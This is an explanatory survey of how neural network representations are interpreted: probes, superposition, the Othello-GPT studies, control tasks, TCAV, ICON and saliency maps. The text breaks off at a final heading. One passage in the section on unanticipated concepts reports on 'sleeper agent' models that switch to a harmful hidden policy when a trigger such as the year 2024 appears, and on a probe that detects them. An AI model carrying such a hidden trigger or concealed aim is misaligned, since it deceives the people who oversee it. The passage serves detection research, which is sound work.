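# Explaining neural network representations without concepts chosen in advance: what existing methods leave out

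## What has to be explained, and what it means not to know the concepts

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the procedure but not what the network learns from it, and they usually cannot tell what it has learned by reading the weights. Much of the research therefore deals with the network's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a chess position. Researchers try to determine which properties of the input these numbers represent. An investigator who already suspects an answer can test it fairly directly. The task is harder when nobody knows beforehand which properties to look for,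 and investigators must still explain what they find in words that a person can understand.

### Activations, directions and descriptions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation. A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a word. Each layer computes a separate activation for every token, often containing thousands of numbers.

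The appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network small enough to read in full. Its input is three whole numbers, i, j and k. Its middle layer computes i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output layer multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. For the input (3, 4, 5), the middle layer's activation is (7, 12, 5) and the output is 12.

An activation with three numbers in it is a point in three-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. We measure an activation along a direction by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Along (1, 0, 0), the activation above measures 7, which is i + j. Along (0, 1, −1), it measures 12 − 5, which is also 7, because subtracting k from the full sum leaves i + j. So a direction can combine several numbers from the list, and more than one direction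 can measure the same property.

"The sum of the first two inputs" is a good description of the first number in this activation because a person who has only those words and a new input, say (2, 9, 1), can work out that the number will be 11. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of interpretability on this kind of agreement. Under that definition, a function is interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning from the same inputs in their own terms, reaches the same results. If the user and the function agree on only some inputs, the function is partly interpretable. Nobody can check every input, since even a ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, so in practice any claim that a description fits rests on a sample of inputs.

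A concept is a property of inputs that a person can grasp and apply to new cases. Barbiero and colleagues describe it as a two-way link, such as the one between the word "red" and red things. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term more broadly for any reusable unit of information in a network, even if people have no natural way to describe it. Barez, Wu and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on concepts of that kind.

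### Find a unit, put it into words, check the words

In a realistic network, the formula for each number involves too many weights to help. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses. For activations, the investigator first finds a unit, which may be a neuron (one number in the list), a direction, a feature that a second program has learned, or a whole activation. A person or program then describes the unit in words, producing a concept description. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" as a typical one for a neuron. Finally, the investigator tests the description. If it fails, either the description is wrong or the unit was a bad choice, and it is often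 unclear which.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between starting with a component and working out its role, and starting with a role and looking for a component that fills it. In the second approach, researchers name the role before they examine the network.

### Why one neuron need not match one concept

The neuron is the obvious unit to start with, and some neurons respond to one recognisable thing. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. How common polysemantic neurons are remains in dispute. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied one possible cause. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features (loosely, properties that it represents) than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

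Three directions in a plane are enough to show how this could work. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the network has to keep track of whether a text is in French, whether it is a contract, and whether it is about cooking. It can give each property a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

| Property of the text | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| In French | 0.5 | 0.87 |
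| A contract | −1 | 0 |
| About cooking | 0.5 | −0.87 |

Each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. For French and cooking, it is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.25 − 0.75.

The first neuron has a value of 0.5 for both a French text and a text about cooking. Someone who collected the inputs that raise it would find French novels and English recipes, and no single description would cover both. The second neuron separates those two but stays at zero for a contract. Neither neuron matches a single concept, but together they represent all three. If the text is a contract and nothing else, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1 for contract and −0.5 for each of the others. A later layer that sets negative numbers to zero then recovers exactly the right values, 1 for contract and 0 for the others.

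For a French recipe, the two directions add up to (1, 0), which measures only 0.5 along each of them, so both properties are still readable but fainter. For a French contract about cooking, all three directions cancel to (0, 0), and none of the properties can be read. Overlapping directions therefore work only if few of the properties occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, a network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The overlaps can be far smaller in spaces with many dimensions than in a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially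 with the number of dimensions.

These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, because a neuron can respond to several concepts without it. Suppose a two-neuron layer holds only two concepts, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts do not interfere, yet both raise the first neuron's activation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats polysemanticity and superposition as related but distinct, with superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

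Whichever explanation is right, the first step gets harder, because the investigator may need directions that involve many neurons and can't tell from the list of numbers which directions those are. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find them. They learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them.

### Encoded or used, faithful or plausible

In the adding network, the first number in the activation is i + j, but the output layer multiplies it by 0. An investigator who knew only that the first number is i + j might conclude that the network adds the first two inputs, then adds the third to the result. This account is plausible, meaning that it convinces, since people often add that way, but it is false because the network does not use the first number to compute its output.

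Information is encoded if someone can read it from an activation, and it is used if the output depends on it. The first number encodes i + j perfectly, but the output does not depend on that number. The usual test for encoding is a probe, a small classifier that an investigator trains to predict a chosen property from activations. A successful probe is no evidence that the model uses the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that, in experiments on language models, high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the models used it for their main task.

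The other distinction is between descriptions that are faithful, meaning true of what the unit does in the network, and those that are merely plausible. "Equal to i + j" is a faithful description of what the first number responds to, while "an intermediate step towards the total" is merely plausible. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people can often find a convincing description for an arbitrarily chosen direction by looking at the inputs that score highest on it. Feldhus and Kopf similarly note that explanations written by language models are more plausible than the output of other methods, but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

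To tell the two apart, researchers intervene, which means they deliberately change an activation and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. If the network added k to its first number, setting that number to 100 would give 105 for the input above, but the output stays at 12. Setting the second number to 100 changes the output to 100. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, an investigator runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is", copies part of its activations into a run on "the capital of France is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the copied part matters to the difference between the prompts. The experiment gives no information about what both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

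Interventions can mislead too. The adding network's output, i + j + k, depends on i + j through the second number, so changing the first number has no effect. Someone who changed only the first number could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use i + j. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes the same problem for grammatical information in language models. If a model holds two copies of the same information and the probe detects the one that doesn't affect the output, deleting that copy changes nothing and the investigator gets a false negative.

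The opposite error happens when a deletion also damages information other than its target, and the output changes because of that damage. Comparing the result with the effect of deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions partly guards against this. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) counts this control among the standard ones. Even without such damage, finding one direction that makes a model refuse requests, or stop refusing them, does not show that refusal has no other representation in the model, as Barez and colleagues note.

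### What the investigator supplies

Explaining representations "without concepts chosen in advance" is a matter of degree. In practice, every method requires the investigator to supply something, and methods differ in how much they require and at which step.

Labels are the hardest thing to supply. To train a probe for "contract", someone has to define contracts well enough to sort thousands of texts by whether they are contracts. The labels settle the first two steps at once, because they provide the words and restrict the search to units that fit them. Sharkey and colleagues observe that even a less supervised form of probing, which looks for an axis between true and false statements, needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

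A method that uses a word list requires less of the investigator, who supplies a fixed vocabulary but does not have to guess in advance which concept each unit represents. The method picks the entry that best fits each unit, so it cannot find a concept that is missing from the list. Some other methods give a language model an activation along with a question. The answer can use any words, but the question fixes its subject, so an investigator who asks about the tone of a reply will get an answer about tone.

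Even less is fixed in advance when a describing model is given the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and writes whatever description seems to fit. This method still relies on prior knowledge, which comes from the describing model and the collection of inputs. Feldhus and Kopf report that such descriptions vary with the prompt and the choice of model, and are often too broad. The inputs matter at least as much. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

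A method probably has to take something as given. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) cites a result that meaningful features cannot emerge from data without some built-in assumption about their form. Two such assumptions are that concepts are directions and that only a few are present at once. Both are much weaker than a list of labels, because they restrict the form of the concepts but not their content. However, the third step is harder without labels. With labels, the investigator can at least count how often the probe is right, but when a description comes from an open vocabulary, there may be no correct answer to check it against.

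### What nobody thought to look for

For many purposes, supplied concepts are good enough. A hospital that worries about a known bias can define it, label it and test for it. But networks often solve problems in ways that nobody would have thought to test for. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a small network that learned to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) with Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining features as properties that humans understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold, for example, may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described.

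A long list of confirmed concepts can still omit one that is decisive for the model's output. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that reports whether an odd number of its input bits are on, where each bit is an independent coin toss. Someone who knows every bit can predict the output perfectly, but someone who knows all but one can do no better than guess. A single missing concept rarely matters this much in real networks.

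In AI safety, the missing item might be a false belief, or an aim that a model does not reveal in its outputs. Barez and colleagues argue that where unknown failures are the main concern, methods that discover concepts may be more useful than methods that need them specified upfront. They also describe a counterexample to a strong version of that claim. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) worked with "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024, and then follow a harmful hidden policy. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and for "no" in answer to questions like whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99 percent, where 50 is chance), although the examples used to compute it contained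 neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

So a broad supplied concept can catch a specific problem that the investigator could not have named. The researchers suggest that it worked here because triggered and normal inputs produced very different activations. An aim that arises by accident in training might not stand out as clearly. Someone also had to suspect danger before looking for it. The method gives each input a score, but it doesn't explain in words what the model is about to do or why the year affects its behavior.

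## Othello-GPT: a probe answers only the question it is given

To train a probe for a supplied concept, the investigator runs the network on many inputs, saves one layer's activation for each, and attaches the correct label to each activation. The probe then learns to predict the labels from the activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. The investigator scores the probe on examples it was not trained on.

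The simplest kind is a linear probe. For an activation x and three possible labels, it computes

softmax(Wx)

where W contains one direction for each label. Multiplying W by x measures the activation along the three directions and gives three scores. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 percent. Training adjusts W in small steps to raise the probability of the correct labels. A nonlinear probe adds a step in the middle:

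softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

The nonlinear probe measures the activation along many directions (W₂), replaces negative values with zero (ReLU), and combines the results (W₁). This lets it detect combinations that can't be measured along any single direction.

### A board the model never saw

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so the colour on a square can change many times in a game.

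Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. A transcript lists only the squares played, such as A4 or H6, so the model never received a board, the rules or the colours of the discs. It had to predict a legal next move, whether or not it was a good one. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another version, trained without any game that opened with C5 (one of the four possible first moves), still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

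One explanation would be that the model keeps track of the board. To check, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty from the activation after each move. Linear probes never got the error rate below 20 percent. On an untrained copy of the network their error rate was about 27 to 29 percent, so training seemed to have added little. Nonlinear probes brought the error down to 1.7 percent on the trained network, but never below 25 percent on the untrained copy.

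Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. They picked a square, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe output a different state for it, and let the model finish its computation. They compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case with the intervention and 2.68 without it. On boards that legal play could never produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board and uses it, and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

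### "Mine" instead of "black"

The first two conclusions have held up better than the third. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained model and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each occupied square "mine" or "yours", relative to the current player. On odd-numbered turns black squares counted as mine, and on even-numbered turns white squares did. With these labels a linear probe was almost always right. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate at any layer, in percent:

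| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4 |

The interventions also became simpler. To turn one of "your" squares into one of "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc from the model's board and left 0.02 errors per case, compared with 2.73 without the intervention.

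Both sets of interventions worked, although they started from different descriptions of the same representation. On any given turn, changing a square from white to black is the same as switching its owner, so an intervention on one square has the same correct result under either description. The interventions could therefore show that the model uses its representation of the board, but not which description fits it better.

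### Why no linear probe finds the colour

Suppose that the activation contains two separate pieces of information, each along its own direction. One is the owner of the square, m, which is +1 for mine and −1 for yours. The other is the turn, t, which is +1 for odd and −1 for even. Colour is the exclusive-or of the two, meaning that it depends on whether they match. Any linear score for "black rather than white" then has the form am + ct + b, where a, c and b are numbers that training can choose freely:

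| Turn | Owner | Colour | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (+1) | Mine (+1) | Black | a + c + b |
| Odd (+1) | Yours (−1) | White | −a + c + b |
| Even (−1) | Mine (+1) | White | a − c + b |
| Even (−1) | Yours (−1) | Black | −a − c + b |

The score must be positive in the two black rows and negative in the two white rows. The scores in the black rows add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The scores in the white rows also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No choice of numbers meets both conditions, so more training data would not help.

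A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to compute the colour: ReLU(m + t − 1) + ReLU(−m − t − 1) equals 1 in both black rows and 0 in both white rows. So the nonlinear probes could compute the colour themselves from information that the model holds in a simpler form.

The linear probes' error rates fit this account. About 53 percent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the others at random would be wrong about 23.5 percent of the time, which is within the table's range of 20 to 25 percent.

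Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". A person sees black and white pieces, but the rules are the same for both players, so a model that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" needs to learn the rules only once. This is obvious in hindsight, but nothing in the first results suggested it. They add that whether a representation is linear also depends on the concept chosen. For example, a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects represents distance nonlinearly but linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

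The better labels also missed some of what the model had learned. Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find that it encodes which discs the latest move has flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction changed its predictions in the right way, though less reliably than the board interventions (0.49 errors against 1.69). From about the middle of the game, the model also often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may have a shortcut for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But changing the represented board in late positions still changes the predictions, so working out the board and then reading off the moves is probably one of several processes the model uses. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examines the question in several other language models, using new probing methods.

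### When the probe learns the task itself

The nonlinear probes in the Othello case computed something that the activations represented only in separate parts. More generally, if an activation preserves all the information in the input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, whether or not the network has computed any part of the answer.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also built a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Cat" might be tag 12 and "ran" tag 37. Since the tags follow no rule, the probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus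 its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with one middle layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on parts of speech is no reason to prefer it, and it could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising. Shrinking its middle layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 left the accuracy at 97.2 percent and raised the selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

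Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher because word identity is easier to decode from it.

The method assumes that a model can't encode random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompting-based probe reached 74 percent on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word's identity, which activations do encode, so a high control score may partly reflect the representation and not just the probe.

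The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe performance, but researchers now often adapt the control to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they had picked up more than position.

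For Othello-GPT, the untrained network serves as a similar control. If the nonlinear probe had learned Othello on its own from traces of the move list, it should also have done well on the untrained network, but it got a quarter of the squares wrong.

### Information the model does not need

A selective probe can still find information that the model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models on data that made a property useless. The models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer.

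Probes still detected the property. In the simplest model, which adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, a probe detected tense with 82.2 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. For the same model trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, accuracy was 82.4 percent. Results were similar for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising words that signalled the property, because no such word appeared in both its training and test data.

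Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 61 percent. This was still above chance, and it was the same whether or not the training data made tense useful.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a model had to predict whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. Probes still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower for smaller models. They conclude that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, because a model that does just as well after a property has been suppressed didn't need that property. These were small, older models, but *Amnesic Probing* found a similar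 gap between what language models encode and what they use.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for the same gap inside newer language models. In their example, a harassment report quotes a toxic remark, and the model then predicts the harmless word "removed". The model may have represented the toxicity internally without expressing it in its output. Their method replaces parts of the model with an approximation made of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time, and traces which features contribute to a chosen number. In earlier work of this kind, that number was usually the next token's score. Palit and colleagues also traced the score of a linear probe and compared the two sets of features.

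In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only to the toxicity probe cut its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those that mattered only to the next token changed the token every time and left the toxicity score at 102. This is good evidence that the two computations are partly separate, but it doesn't show that the toxicity information is unused. Removing the features that the two sets shared lowered the score by 66 and changed the token in 38 percent of cases. The test also covers only the next token, and a concept could affect what the model writes several sentences later. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the features that mattered only to the probe changed the token a quarter of the time. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, doing the same barely changed the truthfulness score.

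### Concept activation vectors: testing for use

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had already tried to build into the method a test of whether the network uses a concept. Their technique, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), works on image classifiers and begins like a probe. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the investigator collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on the two sets. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations for striped pictures.

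The next step measures what happens to the zebra score when an activation moves slightly along v. If f(x) is the activation for picture x, and h is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from it, the directional derivative is

S(x) = lim<sub>ε→0</sub> [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each number in the activation. If a layer had two numbers, with a gradient of (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the derivative along v would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because this is positive, moving the activation slightly in the "stripes" direction would raise the zebra score for that picture. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive.

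Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In one network, this test rejected a high score for dots in the zebra class.

Using TCAV, they found that two widely used classifiers were sensitive to red for fire engines and to the concept "female" for aprons. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered to the class "dumbbell". They also checked the scores against a partly known answer by training networks on photographs with captions printed on them, then testing how well each network did without the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched how much the networks relied on the picture rather than the caption.

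Unlike a plain probe, the directional derivative involves the network's output. It is still a weaker test than the Othello interventions, because it predicts the effect of only a tiny step along the concept vector, and the TCAV score keeps only the sign of that effect. The concept vector also picks up whatever else the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

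The investigator still has to supply the concept. Doctors already know that aneurysms matter in diabetic eye disease, so a hospital can test whether a grading model is sensitive to them. If the model relies on a retinal feature that nobody has named, there is no folder of examples to give to TCAV. Kim and colleagues left discovering concepts automatically to future work, and later researchers have computed TCAV scores for groups of image patches that an algorithm collected.

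### Correlated concepts

Testing concepts one at a time, even sensible ones, can mislead when they tend to occur together. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes and concept activation vectors then pick out concepts that the model doesn't use. For example, if a model relies on a patient's sex, and sex is correlated with income in the test data, a probe for income will do well too.

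Their alternative, ICON, analyzes all the concepts together. It measures how much a layer's activations vary between inputs and calculates the share of this variation that each concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct output. Where concepts explain some of the same variation, ICON assigns that part to the concept that contributes most strongly. This rule is a convention, since statistics alone cannot determine how to divide shared variation, and it could understate the contribution of a weaker concept that the model does use. ICON also reports the share that none of the concepts explains.

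Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without any microscope artifact, so it could not have learned to rely on one. They then inserted the artifact into test images, mostly those of melanoma. As the correlation between artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe attributed up to 12 percent of the total importance to the artifact, while ICON attributed less than 1 percent to it in the last two layers.

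Two brain-scan models gave a less artificial test. One identified binge drinkers with 60 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. Probes pointed to sex, several health-related concepts and binge drinking itself, while ICON attributed the final layer mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53 percent, which supports ICON's attribution. The other model estimated people's age. Apart from age, probes ranked employment status highest. ICON gave it almost no weight, and a separate statistical test found no significant dependence on it once age and the other top-ranked concepts were held fixed.

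In the age model, age and 30 other concepts left 22 percent of the variation in the final prediction unexplained. An investigator can tell from such a figure that the list may be incomplete, which an ordinary probe cannot show. But the figure does not distinguish a missing concept from one that the model encodes nonlinearly, and as Rane and colleagues say, ICON cannot discover concepts outside the list. Given only "black", "white" and "empty" for Othello-GPT, ICON would presumably report a large unexplained share without identifying "mine" as the missing concept.

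### When the concept is known

Probes are still useful for detecting a concept that someone has already defined well. They have outperformed sparse autoencoders at this, and they take very little compute to run.

Most of the effort goes into the examples. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (*What are They Thinking?*, 2026) built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and tried to exclude any pattern that would reveal the label. They took sentences from old novels as templates and had a language model write two new versions of each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. They then used a second prompt to have a language model relabel every sentence according to a written definition, and refined this prompt until the labels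 matched human labels more than 90 percent of the time. They kept only pairs whose two sentences received opposite labels, so sentence structure alone would not help a probe much.

Linear probes trained on these examples detected all four concepts well above chance in seven language models. A probe for Llama-3-8B has about 4,000 weights, and Abdelwahab and colleagues could compress their probes to fewer than 80 weights while keeping good accuracy. They also ran the probes on stories word by word and found that the ambition score rose and fell with the text. Using a second language model to read everything would take far more compute, and it would have access only to the text, which is a problem if the model under study produces deceptive text. The same dataset can also be used to train probes for any new model, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs compute-heavy retraining for each model and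 gives no control over which concepts it finds. However, if the written definition of ambition leaves out a quiet kind of ambition, the labels used to train the probe will leave it out too, and high accuracy on those labels won't reveal the omission.

A probe trained without labels still needs someone to interpret its results. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) attached such a probe to V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video. The probe assigns each activation to one of eight symbols, which it learns from the activations alone. Some symbols appeared more often for one kind of action than for another, by a small but statistically significant margin. Liu notes that a symbol such as number 5 has no meaning of its own, so someone has to work out what it stands for by looking at the videos that produce it.

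## Hidden cues in image classifiers: what feature attribution misses

Feature attribution needs no labels and no list of concepts. The investigator supplies one input and one output, such as a photograph and the network's score for "zebra", and the method scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to that output. In a photograph the parts are pixels, and software usually displays their scores as a heat map, also called a saliency map. A person then works out what the bright areas have in common.

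Attribution therefore seems like a good way to find cues that nobody thought to test for, and it has sometimes worked. In 2016, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues used an attribution method to show that a classifier identified wolves by the snow in the background. It is harder to tell whether attribution also reveals such cues to people who don't already suspect them.

### Three ways to score a pixel

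The simplest method is the gradient map. If S(x) is the network's score for a class, pixel i gets the value ∂S/∂x<sub>i</sub>, which is how fast S changes when that pixel alone changes slightly. These maps tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the picture with random noise added. Another variant, guided backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU as it works back from the output to the pixels.

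A gradient covers only tiny changes. If the network is already certain of its answer, a small change to any pixel may have almost no effect, even if that pixel helped to make it certain. Integrated gradients deals with this by comparing the input x with a baseline b, often an all-black image:

IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = (x<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

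As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture changes gradually from the baseline to the actual input. A pixel's score is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the total change in that pixel. The scores of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness.

Shapley scores come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Starting from the baseline, we switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time and record how much each switch changes the output. An input's score is its average contribution over all possible orders, and these scores are also complete. Ten inputs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so software normally estimates the average. SHAP, a widely used version, takes values from the training data for the inputs that haven't been switched yet.

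### Two functions with the same scores

The functions f = x₁x₂ and g = 1.5x₁ + x₂ both equal 6 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

For f, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5. Since x₁ changes by 2, its integrated-gradients score is 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its score is also 3. For g, the gradients are constant, so the scores are 1.5 × 2 = 3 and 1 × 3 = 3.

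Shapley scores do not distinguish f from g either. In f, switching on x₁ first adds nothing and switching it on second adds 6, for an average of 3, and the same goes for x₂. In g, each input adds 3 in either order. The plain gradients, (3, 2) for f and (1.5, 1) for g, differ in size but would look identical after the usual rescaling for heat maps.

When x₂ drops to 0, f falls to 0, while g falls only to 3. If x₁ were a shadow on an X-ray and x₂ a hospital's tag, f would indicate disease only if both were present, while g would count each as separate evidence. Someone could learn the effect of removing the tag by running the model again without it, but could not predict that effect from the two scores alone.

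### Heat maps of untrained networks

A faithful heat map should at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output back, and recomputing the heat maps after each block.

Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did the maps from GradCAM, a method that makes coarser maps from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks were randomized, but the signs of the scores, which distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, almost immediately stopped correlating with the original signs. Looking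 only at which pixels were bright would not have revealed this change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still produced maps that traced the shape of a handwritten zero.

Integrated gradients can produce a map that shows an object's outline partly because it multiplies something like a gradient by the picture itself, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. The network's architecture also contributes. In a network with a single three-by-three filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map resembles the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing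 tool that needs no trained network. A viewer who expects the network to use the bird in a picture will find the bird's outline convincing whether or not the network used it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the data. The paper uses images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients. A method's failure on the original test therefore doesn't prove that it always ignores the weights. Passing also proves little, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

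Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier and reports low similarity after randomisation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates, lists feature attribution among several kinds of method that can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

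### A tag, a pair of stripes and a blur

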